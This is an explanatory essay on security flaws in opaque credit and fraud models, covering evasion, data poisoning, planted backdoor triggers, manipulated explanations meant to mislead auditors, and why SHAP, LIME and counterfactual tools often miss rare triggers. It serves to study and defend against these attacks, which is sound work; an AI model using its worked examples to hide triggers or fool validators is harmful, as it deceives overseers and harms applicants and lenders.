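# Security Flaws Hidden by Opaque Financial AI Models, and What Explanations Reveal or Conceal

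## Opaque financial models and the people who might attack them

Banks, insurers and trading firms use machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data, to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to stop, how to price a policy and when to trade. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that the people responsible for them cannot tell by inspecting them why they produce a given output. Complaints about opacity usually concern fairness, since refused applicants want a reason and regulators want to check it. Opacity is also a security problem, because nobody can tell by inspecting an opaque model whether someone has tampered with it or whether a trivial change to an application form would turn a refusal into an approval.

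Firms try to make up for their models' opacity with explanation tools, which they apply to a finished model to find out which inputs drove an output. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. This definition concerns outputs, which people examine one at a time. A lender could have a good explanation for every decision it has examined and still not know how the model would treat a kind of application it has never received.

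### What goes in and what comes out

Credit and fraud models mostly work on tabular data, with one row for each loan application or card payment. In 2025 the euro area's banking supervisor held workshops with 13 banks that use AI for these two jobs. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that the banks mainly used models built from decision trees for both jobs, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. They warn against generalising from such a small sample.

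A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a row (is the income above 30,000? has the applicant missed a payment?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a credit model with M trees, the estimated probability of default on an application x is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))), where F(x) = b + η·h₁(x) + η·h₂(x) + … + η·h_M(x).

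Here h₁(x) is the first tree's output for that application, b is a starting value, and η is a small step size that limits the influence of any single tree.

A hypothetical lender has a loan model with 500 such trees, each with up to 32 end points, trained on 200,000 past loans. The model has eight input fields. The applicant supplies five: income, months in the current job, amount requested, loan purpose and postcode. A credit bureau supplies existing debt, missed payments and the age of the oldest account. The lender approves an application automatically if p is below 8% and refuses it otherwise.

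Full automation of this kind is realistic for small loans but much less so for large ones. ECB Banking Supervision's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the annex to the workshop findings, reports that credit models support human decisions except for small retail loans, which banks sometimes automate. Having a "human in the loop" can be a weak safeguard, though, because at some banks it meant only that a person would explain the decision to a customer who asked.

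A fraud model takes in a payment's amount, merchant, time, device and location, along with summaries of the customer's recent activity. It outputs a score, and a high score raises an alert for an investigator or blocks the payment. Neural networks suit this work because they can take in a whole sequence of payments. They consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. A network may have millions of weights, and individual weights mean little by themselves.

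Trading models take in prices, volumes and the order book (the list of standing offers to buy and sell), and produce a forecast or an order. Anyone who trades can change these inputs, which matters for security. Language models take in text and produce text, such as answers to customers, summaries of contracts and program code. Their use has spread quickly, but mostly in tasks peripheral to the decisions above. None of the 13 banks used generative AI to score credit or detect fraud.

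### How many firms use such models, and how well they understand them

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the survey's 196 respondents use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Generative AI makes up 56% of reported systems, but no more than 9% of firms expected to let AI agents execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the coming year.

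Figures from elsewhere are similar. Pedro Machado of the European Central Bank's supervisory arm said in a keynote that over 85% of large supervised banks deploy AI, according to a summary by the consultancy iason (2026). *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 81% of the financial firms surveyed were adopting AI at some level. Three quarters used classical machine learning, which includes boosted trees. Fraud detection had reached at least the pilot stage at 57% of firms, and credit risk modelling at 54%.

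In the UK survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% reported it for systems from outside suppliers (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). For bought-in systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contracts. This gap is more worrying because outside suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms rate as most material to their business, up from 35% two years earlier, so firms appear to know least about the majority of their most important systems.

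These are firms' opinions of themselves, and "deep knowledge" probably means knowing a model's design, data and performance. A firm can know all of that and still miss a hidden behaviour. Use of explanation tools is a somewhat more objective measure. The Cambridge survey found that only half of 340 institutions used any, while the rest did not or were unsure. Of 131 AI vendors, 52% rated their financial clients' skill with such tools as low or nonexistent. Among regulators, 56% put opacity among their top five risks, compared with 37% of the industry.

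### Three sources of opacity

Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity. Even someone with the loan model's complete file can't follow how it reaches a decision. Any one of its 500 trees can be read and makes some sense, but the decision depends on their sum, over as many as 16,000 end points, which is too much to hold in mind. The Cambridge Centre notes that some critics want firms to use only models simple enough to read, even if this makes them somewhat less accurate. Banks in the ECB's sample took a middle course by keeping older scoring tools alongside the new ones for at least an initial period, partly because this reassured them about explanations.

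A model that is simple enough to read can still be opaque to a client if its vendor treats it as a trade secret. The client submits a row of data and receives a score. This is called black-box access, meaning that the client can query the model but cannot see its parameters. White-box access includes seeing the parameters as well. The client may also know little about the training data. In the UK survey, 34% of firms named limited transparency into outside systems as a major constraint on using them.

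The remaining source of opacity is inside the firm. A bank may build its own model and still give its validator, the person or team that checks the model independently of its developers, only a query tool and a report from the developers. There can be good reasons for this, since training records hold personal data and a fraud model loses some of its value if its rules leak. The ECB's annex lists confidentiality among banks' reasons for building credit models in-house, so banks do have this concern, but figures for how often it limits validators' access are hard to find.

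It helps to distinguish secrecy, restricted access and complexity because their remedies differ. A contract clause or a change in permissions can end the first two but cannot reduce complexity. Secrecy certainly hinders validators. It also makes an attacker's job harder, but it only sometimes stops the attack. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, describes attackers who build a substitute model, use it to work out altered inputs, and then try those inputs on the proprietary model. This can succeed because models that do the same job often draw similar boundaries between yes and no.

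### Why a good test score does not show that a model is secure

Developers judge a model on held-out data, past cases that they kept back from training. Suppose the loan model does well on 50,000 of them. That is evidence about the average application. It is close to no evidence about rare ones, and the arithmetic is simple. Let q be the share of honest applications that fall in some unusual group, and suppose the model gets every one of that group wrong. The overall error rate is then

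error = (1 − q) × (error on everything else) + q × 1,

so the group adds at most q to the average. If the unusual combination turns up once in a million honest applications, a test set of 50,000 has about a 95% chance of containing none at all. If one does turn up, measured accuracy falls by 0.002 percentage points, and no one will notice.

An attacker who knows which combination of inputs produces the output they want can use it in every application. The attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that produce that output, can therefore be close to 100% even for a model with excellent test results. Accuracy is an average over the cases that customers bring, so it does not measure how secure the model is against the worst case somebody can construct.

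The data create two further problems. Fraud is rare, and if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model that clears every payment is 99.9% accurate. Practitioners therefore use scores such as PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks the rare cases above the ordinary ones. But PR-AUC is still computed from the frauds on file, where any fraud that nobody caught is labelled "honest". The second problem is that developers usually split a single file into training cases and held-out cases. If someone has corrupted the file, both sets contain the corruption, and a model that has learned the false pattern is scored as correct when it applies it.

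### Who might attack, and what each of them controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by when they occur in a model's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Capability is the best starting point in finance because different people can reach very different parts of the system.

| Who | What they control | What they can usually see | What they might do |
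|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant or fraudster | Some input fields of their own application or payment | The decision, perhaps with a stated reason | Alter the input; use hidden behaviour that someone else planted |
| Data contributor, such as a broker or data vendor | Some training records | Their own records | Corrupt those records |
| Supplier | The whole training process | Everything about the model | Build in hidden behaviour |
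| Insider | The parameters of the live model, or the code around it | Much or all of the model | Change the model without authority |
| The model's owner | The model, and often what an auditor receives | Everything | Mislead the auditor |

Applicants are the least powerful potential attackers and by far the most numerous. They also face limits that attackers in other fields do not. In image recognition research, an attacker may slightly change any pixel, but a loan applicant cannot edit the credit bureau's record of missed payments, and a company that adjusts its accounts has to keep them adding up. Zeng and colleagues emphasize these constraints and also note that attackers in finance often use legitimate channels, filling in a form, making a payment or placing an order as any customer would.

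An outsider who breaks into a bank's systems can gain the same access as an insider, and such break-ins may be getting easier. PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, warned that the most advanced AI models favour attackers in the short to medium term. The warning concerned cyber defence in general and did not mention tampering with credit models, but an intruder with write access to a server can also alter the model stored there.

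The model's owner wants the model to work, but can still be an attacker whose victim is whoever checks it. A lender whose model relies on something unlawful, or merely embarrassing, has a motive to satisfy the auditor without changing the model. The lender is also well placed to do so, because the auditor commonly depends on it for access.

### Four kinds of attack on the loan model

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained model makes the wrong decision. For example, an applicant whose estimated default risk is 8.4%, just over the lender's limit, changes the stated loan purpose from "business" to "home improvement" and rounds 23 months in the job up to 24. The estimate drops to 7.7% and the lender approves the loan, although the applicant's ability to repay hasn't changed. Tree models are prone to this because their output changes in jumps. A small edit that moves a field across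 a threshold can change the result of many trees at once.

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model's training data so that the model makes errors. For example, a broker who passes repayment histories to a lender could mark some defaults as repaid, so that the next version of the loan model underestimates the risk of customers like the broker's own. The damage can continue after the broker is gone, because later versions learn from the records of loans that the model approved. None of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops let a model keep learning by itself after deployment, so each retraining was a deliberate step at which somebody could check the data.

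A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The supplier of the loan model might make it approve any application for exactly 7,313 with "wedding" as the purpose, and behave correctly otherwise. Poisoned records are one way to plant a backdoor, but a supplier who runs the training, or an insider who can edit the live parameters, may not need them.

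Explanation manipulation means arranging the model, the data or the explanation procedure so that explanations misrepresent how the model makes decisions. Suppose the loan model relies heavily on postcode, which closely tracks ethnicity in the lender's city. The lender makes the auditor's explanation tool rank income and missed payments highest and postcode near the bottom. Every applicant gets the same decision as before, and the auditor signs off. Someone who had planted the wedding backdoor might also want to manipulate explanations, so that an approval caused by the trigger would appear to be based on a good income.

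## What explanation tools compute and what they leave out

Most explanation tools take one case and return an attribution for each input feature, a number for how much that feature contributed to the output. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients work this way. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the case that would change the decision. A small model with a known flaw makes it easier to see what each method can detect.

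Suppose a lender uses the score

score = 600 + 40z + 200T

and approves anyone who reaches 680. Here z is income in standardised form: 0 is average, each unit is one standard deviation, and incomes follow a normal distribution. T is 1 if the amount requested ends in 37 and 0 otherwise. One application in 1,000 has such an amount, whatever the applicant's income. Someone with z = −1 who asks for 12,000 scores 560, and the lender declines. If the same person asks for 12,037, they score 760 and get the loan.

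The ending 37 triggers a backdoor. With it, about 99.9% of applicants pass, compared with only the top 2.3% of earners without it. Anyone who reads the formula can see the flaw, but the validator in this example has only black-box access.

### SHAP

SHAP divides the gap between one case's output and the average output among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a team's winnings among its players. Let the players join the team one at a time, note how much the total rises when a given player joins, and average that rise over every possible order of joining. With features as the players and F as the full set of them, the attribution of feature i is

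φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

S is a set of features that have already joined, and v(S) is the model's output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

The awkward part is v(S), because most models can't run with half their inputs missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the average output among cases that share the known values. That is hard to estimate, so tools usually treat the features as independent and fill the gaps from a background sample, which is a set of ordinary records:

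v(S) = average, over background rows b, of f(the case's values for S, b's values for everything else).

For a model that is a plain weighted sum, all this reduces to something simple. Each feature's attribution is its weight times the distance of its value from the average. In the example, income gets 40z and the trigger gets 200(T − 0.001). The average score is 600.2, and the applicant with z = −1 gets these explanations:

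| Amount requested | Average score | Income | Loan amount | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 600.2 | −40 | −0.2 | 560 |
| 12,037 | 600.2 | −40 | +199.8 | 760 |

The second row exposes the backdoor, because an ending that should be irrelevant added 199.8 points, five times the effect of the applicant's income. An explanation tool reveals this only if someone runs it on that record or one like it.

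The attributions in each row add up to the score, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof applies to a given v, which depends on the background sample, so it doesn't show that SHAP gives the one correct explanation, as is sometimes assumed. If the validator compares the same applicant with people whose incomes average z = 2, the attribution for income goes from −40 to −120, and each value is correct for its own background sample.

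Exact calculation for a model with d features requires evaluating 2^(d−1) subsets for each feature. That is 128 subsets per feature for the loan model with eight fields and more than 500,000 for a model with twenty, so general-purpose versions sample the subsets. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a shortcut that computes exact values quickly for boosted trees.

Filling gaps with values from other people's records also creates applicants who could not exist, such as one with twenty missed payments on an account opened last month. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats these impossible applicants. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses, and *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys the methods.

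### LIME

LIME replaces the complex model with a simple one that is meant to be accurate only near the case in question. The procedure of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, has four steps:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the case.
2. Run the complex model f on each copy u and record the output f(u).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, w(u) = exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how wide "near" is.
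4. Fit a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, by making Σ w(u) × (f(u) − g(u))² as small as possible.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the example, LIME's coefficient for income is about 40 for every applicant, because the score always rises by 40 per unit of income. SHAP gives −40 to the applicant with z = −1 and 0 to one with an average income. LIME measures the slope here, while SHAP measures income's contribution to the score, so a validator who compares them will see a conflict even though both tools are working correctly.

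LIME's default settings would make it bad at finding this trigger. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME by default sorts each continuous feature into quartiles and fits g to which quartile a value falls in. The copies in the same quartile as 12,037 have amounts like 11,412 or 12,590, and hardly any end in 37. The extra 200 points therefore rarely appear in the data LIME fits, so it could give the loan amount a coefficient near zero even when explaining the triggered application.

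This is easy to detect, because the simple model would predict a score of about 560 for an application that actually scored 760. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful simple model where the complex one is highly nonlinear near the application being explained, and they suggest reporting how well the simple model fits. But a fit averaged over the copies would look excellent here, so the comparison has to include the application itself.

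### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as one input changes slightly. It is easy to compute for a neural network but can mislead as an explanation. If a fraud score is already at its maximum, one more suspicious payment can't raise it, so the gradient for suspicious payments is zero even though they produced the high score.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get round this by adding up gradients along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline x′, a neutral reference input, to the actual input x:

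IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the real case, and the method attributes to each feature the change in output that its own movement causes. The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in output, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. It holds if F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Boosted trees don't meet this condition because their output changes in jumps. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so the formula gives every feature an attribution of zero. The method therefore suits the neural networks that some banks use to detect fraud, but not the tree models they use for credit decisions.

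In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. Suppose a neural network has learned the trigger as a very narrow spike in the score at 12,037. With a baseline amount of zero, 300 evenly spaced points are about 40 apart and will probably miss the climb up the spike. The attributions would then add up to about 200 less than the true change in the score. A validator who checked this total would see that something was missing but not what it was.

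The choice of a straight-line path also affects the result. A lender might cap a loan at the lower of two limits, one based on income and one on collateral. Both are 0 at the baseline, and for one applicant the income limit is 1 and the collateral limit is 3 (in tens of thousands). The income limit is always the lower one along the straight line, so integrated gradients attributes the whole increase in the cap to income. SHAP with the same baseline raises one limit at a time and averages over the two orders. Whichever limit is raised second lifts the cap from 0 to 1, so each gets half. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this function, min(x₁, x₂), and concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also argue that their method is the only one of its family that treats interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution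 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of assumptions.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant, for example, that the lender refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have granted it on £45,000. The example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who wanted explanations that people could act on without understanding the model. Their method looks for an altered case x′ that makes

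λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible, where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d is the distance from the original case. The computer keeps raising λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d they suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

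The applicant with z = −1 could reach 680 by raising their income to z = 2. The typical spread of z is 0.67, so the distance is 3/0.67, or about 4.4. If the typical spread of loan amounts is 4,000, asking for 12,037 instead of 12,000 is a distance of 37/4,000, or about 0.01. Adding 37 to the request is by far the closest counterfactual, and a tool that found it would have exposed the backdoor.

A search for counterfactual explanations can also find an attack. Researchers who study evasion attacks look for the smallest change to an input that changes a model's decision, which Wachter and colleagues describe as "a counterfactual by a different name". They add that the altered case should be possible as well as close to the original. When they ran their own search on law students' records, it returned fractional values for race, a field that allows only 0 or 1, until they restricted it to allowed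 values.

Whether a tool finds the trigger depends on how it searches. Wachter and colleagues' method follows gradients from random starting points. The score doesn't change with the loan amount except at isolated values, so there is no gradient to follow, and the method would probably return a higher income as the change to make. A cruder search that tried every amount between 11,950 and 12,050 would find the trigger quickly.

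### How averages bury a rare rule

Validators can't read an explanation for every customer, so they summarise. The usual summary, which Baniecki and Biecek give as a formula, adds up the absolute attributions of each feature over many cases and ranks the features by the result. Dividing by the number of cases gives an average. In the example these averages are

income: 40 × E|z| = 40 × √(2/π) ≈ 31.9

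loan amount: 200 × 2 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.4.

Income looks 80 times as important as the loan amount. In a model with more features, the loan amount would be near the bottom of the list, and a busy validator would have little reason to recheck it. Yet giving the loan amount the right ending would turn a refusal into an approval for nearly 98% of all applicants. The average correctly measures how much a feature moved the scores of the people who applied, but hardly any of them happened to use the trigger.

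*Explainable AI for Trees* describes a partial remedy: plotting each record's attribution as a separate dot. In its example, a mortality model, some measurements matter little on average but a great deal for a few people, whose dots form a long tail. A triggered loan application would appear as a lone dot at +199.8.

But the dot appears only if the sample contains a triggered record. In *Explainable AI in Credit Risk Management*, Hadji Misheva, Hirsa and colleagues (2021) found the general-purpose version of SHAP too slow for their test set of more than 100,000 loans, so they used samples of 100 and 2,000. If one record per 1,000 contains a trigger, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of 2,000 has about an 86% chance. Real attackers would do better to choose a trigger that honest customers never produce, and then no sample of past applications would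 contain it.

A better way of choosing cases may not help. Ribeiro and colleagues offer a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases for a person to read, favouring features that explain many cases. If the loan amount matters a little in ordinary applications, one ordinary application already covers that feature, so the triggered application adds nothing by the procedure's measure.

Even with the right record, the validator learns only that the loan amount added 199.8 points. They would have to try 12,036 and 12,038 to discover that the last two digits were responsible. A trigger with several parts is even harder to identify. Suppose the 200 points required both a particular amount and "wedding" as the loan purpose, as in the backdoor described earlier. Whichever feature is added second then brings in the whole bonus, so SHAP, which averages over both orders, gives each about 100 points.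 With k rare parts, each gets about 200/k. With seven parts, that is under 29 points each, less than income's average, and the list doesn't show that the parts work only together.

### Explanations that change or conflict

Validators also have to decide which explanation to believe, because SHAP can give different explanations for the same case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case with the same model, changing only the random seed for the background sample. They used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. One of their datasets was 45,000 borrower records with ten features from the public Give Me Some Credit data. For a neural network trained on this dataset, the top feature differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. A better way of choosing the background rows reduced this to 32.0%.

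That is alarming if the lender has to give the applicant a main reason for refusal. But the result varies a lot between datasets. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset, the usual top feature ranked first about 96–97% of the time. The attributions themselves changed only slightly on both datasets. Hwang and colleagues suggest that when several features have nearly equal attributions, a slight change is enough to reorder them. They could not fully control the sampling of feature subsets, so some of the variation may come from that sampling rather than from the background rows. Exact methods for trees should avoid the variation caused by sampling feature subsets.

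Condensing the background data into a few typical rows made the reruns agree much better. But on the same credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that between 78% and 90% of the resulting explanations had clearly different top three features from those they got with the full training data as background. Explanations can therefore be stable across reruns but measure the prediction against a different baseline from the full data.

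When features are correlated, SHAP values can also differ between models that give identical scores. Suppose the lender records income twice, once as declared and once from payroll, and the two always match. A model that multiplies one of them by 40 gives every applicant the same score as a model that multiplies each by 20 and adds the results. SHAP assigns −40 to one field in the first model and −20 to each of the two fields in the second. Accidents of training may determine which model the lender gets.

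Pratama and Tseng (2026) report a similar result in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, which combined several models to predict default on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. A previous default was one of the strongest signs of risk in a simple logistic regression on the same data, but it ranked sixteenth of seventeen features in the combined model. The lender's own loan grade already reflected previous defaults, so their effect was attributed to the grade. A validator who tested only the top ten features for tampering would skip previous defaults.

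Pratama and Tseng also compared SHAP with LIME on the combined model. The two methods' top-ten lists shared eight features, but the rankings of those eight agreed only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. These figures are approximate because they explained only 100 cases with SHAP and 50 with LIME. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports less overlap on the German Credit dataset, with six of the top ten features in common.

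Explanation tools can give different reasons for the same decision, which researchers call the disagreement problem. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, attributes it partly to complex models usually having no single true reason for a decision. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to resolve it. The paper illustrates the problem by applying several counterfactual algorithms to one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm's answer was to open a bank account, and another's was to acquire other investments. A third changed all fourteen fields, including the applicant's sex, and another found no answer.

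Goethals and colleagues point out that developers debugging their own model can benefit from explanations that disagree, because they get several views of the model. Disagreement is more of a problem in a security check, where an odd attribution could be a sign of tampering or could be noise. Patel's experiment shows how to distinguish some of these cases. He reran each tool with nothing changed to measure how much the attributions varied, then counted a change as real only if it exceeded that variation. On census income data, grouping ages into bins moved SHAP's attribution for age beyond the noise in all six versions of the test, and LIME's in only two.

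### What explanations do catch

The case for explanation tools is strongest when a model has a common fault that its test score conceals. Ribeiro and colleagues studied a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages about the same two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A version trained on cleaned data did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the worse classifier. After reading explanations, most people without technical training picked the better one.

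In another of their experiments, 27 graduate students looked at a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before they saw explanations, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The researchers had deliberately built a bad classifier, and neither experiment involved finance, but anyone who validates credit models will recognize this kind of error.

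Hadji Misheva and colleagues' loan study appears to contain a real example of data leakage. Their models predicted default on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform, and most were more than 99% accurate, which is high enough to make any validator suspicious. SHAP's five most important features included the total the borrower had paid so far and the money recovered after the lender had written the loan off. Neither figure exists when someone applies for a loan, and the second nearly reveals the outcome. The SHAP ranking made the leak visible, whereas a test score would only have made the model look good. Yet the paper describes the explanations as in line with financial logic. Recoveries do indicate a bad loan, but someone still had to check when each field becomes available.

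These tools are worth keeping even though they miss backdoors. Leaked fields and implausible features are probably far more common in banks than sabotage, and they affect so many cases that a modest sample of explanations will usually include them.

### Explaining a case and bounding the worst case

A security check has to cover applications that nobody has submitted yet. Write A(x) for every version of an application x that the applicant could send in, given what they control. The lender wants to know that nobody can turn a justified refusal into an approval, which means that

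the maximum of f(x′) over all x′ in A(x) is below 680.

SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients don't calculate or bound this maximum. For the applicant who asks for 12,000, SHAP gives −40 for income and −0.2 for the loan amount. Both values are exact, but the maximum is at least 760 because an amount ending in 37 is always within 50 of the amount the applicant intended to request.

A random background sample of 100 rows has about a 90% chance of containing no triggered record. With such a sample, SHAP gives every applicant without the trigger identical explanations under the lender's model and under a model without the trigger, 600 + 40z. A validator could not tell which model the lender was running, however many of these explanations they studied, because computing them never involves running the model on a triggered record. With more background rows the difference would reappear, but only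 as the −0.2 in the table above, which is easy to mistake for noise.

Counterfactual explanations come closest to a worst-case test because they search for a change that flips the decision, but they can only reveal a flaw, not rule one out. If the search finds that 37 extra pounds secure the loan, anyone can confirm the flaw, whereas a search that finds no change that small may have looked in the wrong places. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about discrimination: a counterfactual that changes a person's race shows that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race alone does not show that it was irrelevant. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that no explanation produced after the fact can certify that a model is fair.

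Besides computing attributions, Pratama and Tseng measured how much their model's estimated probability of default changed when they randomly altered the inputs by about 1%. It moved by 7.8 percentage points on average and by 32.8 at most. An applicant who searched for the most helpful change of that size could do at least as well as these random changes, and probably better.

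## Altered inputs that change credit and fraud decisions

Evasion attacks on credit models are usually attempts to get a loan that the lender should refuse, while those on fraud models are attempts to get a fraudulent payment through.

Researchers usually set the problem up as follows. For a record x that the model f classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an altered record x′ with

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

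The second condition caps the size of the change at ε, the attacker's budget. Size often means the largest change to any single field, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every field by up to 0.1 at once.

With white-box access to a neural network, the attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows which way to move each field. The simplest method takes one step of size ε in every field. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves any field that has passed its limit back to that limit. Neither method works directly on boosted trees, because their output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero between them. An attacker can instead query the model many times and keep the changes that help, or use a neural network as the kind of substitute model described earlier.

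### Records that could not exist

The idea of a budget comes from image recognition. If every pixel changes slightly, a person still sees the same picture, so the correct answer stays the same. In a financial record, even a small change can change the correct answer. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, gives the example of an applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field is different, but the record now describes a riskier applicant, so a refusal would be correct.

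Some fields in a financial record are fixed, as noted earlier, and others accept only certain values. Models typically encode card type as a group of columns, so a Visa card has a 1 in the Visa column and a 0 in the others. A gradient attack can change these values to 0.9 for Visa and 0.1 for Mastercard, which doesn't correspond to any real card.

Arithmetic links other fields together. For a loan of L over t months at a monthly interest rate r,

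instalment = L × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332.14. If the applicant asks for 9,700 instead, the instalment falls to 322.18. A simple check would reject a record that combines 9,700 with the old instalment, because those figures imply a rate of about 1.18% a month, not the stated 1%.

An attack that changes the amount and the instalment separately will almost never produce a pair that fits the formula. A feasible adversarial example must change the decision and obey all of these rules. Some researchers still don't require this. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, a 2026 study of large pre-trained models for tabular data, treats every field as editable and enforces no rules between fields.

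### One model, three tests

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that measures how much the rules matter. It uses four public datasets: real card payments from 2013, online payments (IEEE-CIS), loans from Lending Club, and simulated card payments (Sparkov). The models are a small neural network, boosted trees, and an ensemble that averages the outputs of those two and a logistic regression.

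They attacked the neural network with a ten-step gradient method from Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy's *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, using a budget of 0.1 on the model's standardised inputs. For numerical fields, this is a tenth of a standard deviation. They then compared three protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules.
- **Filtered afterwards:** the attack is the same, but the testers discard altered records that break a rule.
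- **Rules enforced during the attack:** after each step, the program repairs the record, for example by recalculating the instalment. A stricter version also freezes every field that the attacker couldn't edit.

The results below are averages over three runs. A feasible change is an altered record that obeys the rules and receives a different decision.

| Dataset | PR-AUC, no attack | PR-AUC, unconstrained attack | Feasible changes, filtered afterwards | Feasible changes, rules enforced | Feasible changes, rules enforced and editable fields only |
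|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments, 2013 | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On IEEE-CIS, none of the records altered by the unconstrained attack was feasible, so the severe damage it appears to do to the fraud detector overstates the risk. Filtering out infeasible records leads to understating the risk instead. On Lending Club, it left 3.7 feasible changes, which would reassure most validators, but an attack that followed the feasibility rules found 2,832.3, or about a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. PR-AUC under attack was 0.105 with and without the rules, so following them barely weakened the attack. The unconstrained attack produced invalid loans mainly because it never recalculated the instalment.

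The figure of 2,832.3 changed decisions probably overstates what dishonest borrowers could do, because it counts changes in both directions. The attack appears to have also altered good borrowers' records to make them look bad, which would explain why PR-AUC fell to about half of what random ranking would score on a dataset where 20% of loans default. Good borrowers have no reason to make themselves look bad. Some of the other changes may not be errors, because a person who asks for a smaller loan may really be more likely to repay it.

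### Who can edit what

Restricting the attacker to editable fields cut feasible changes on IEEE-CIS from 93.7 to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to much of the dataset's predictive information being in fields that the payment platform generates and a fraudster can't edit. On Lending Club, by contrast, the model relies heavily on things borrowers state or choose, such as income, loan amount and term.

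The restriction increased the number of feasible changes on Lending Club. The attack changed about 2,830 decisions with or without the restriction, but only 73% of the altered records were valid without it. This is probably because the repair step corrected the instalment but didn't enforce the other rules, such as the rule that a borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. The restricted attack couldn't break that rule because it couldn't change the account fields.

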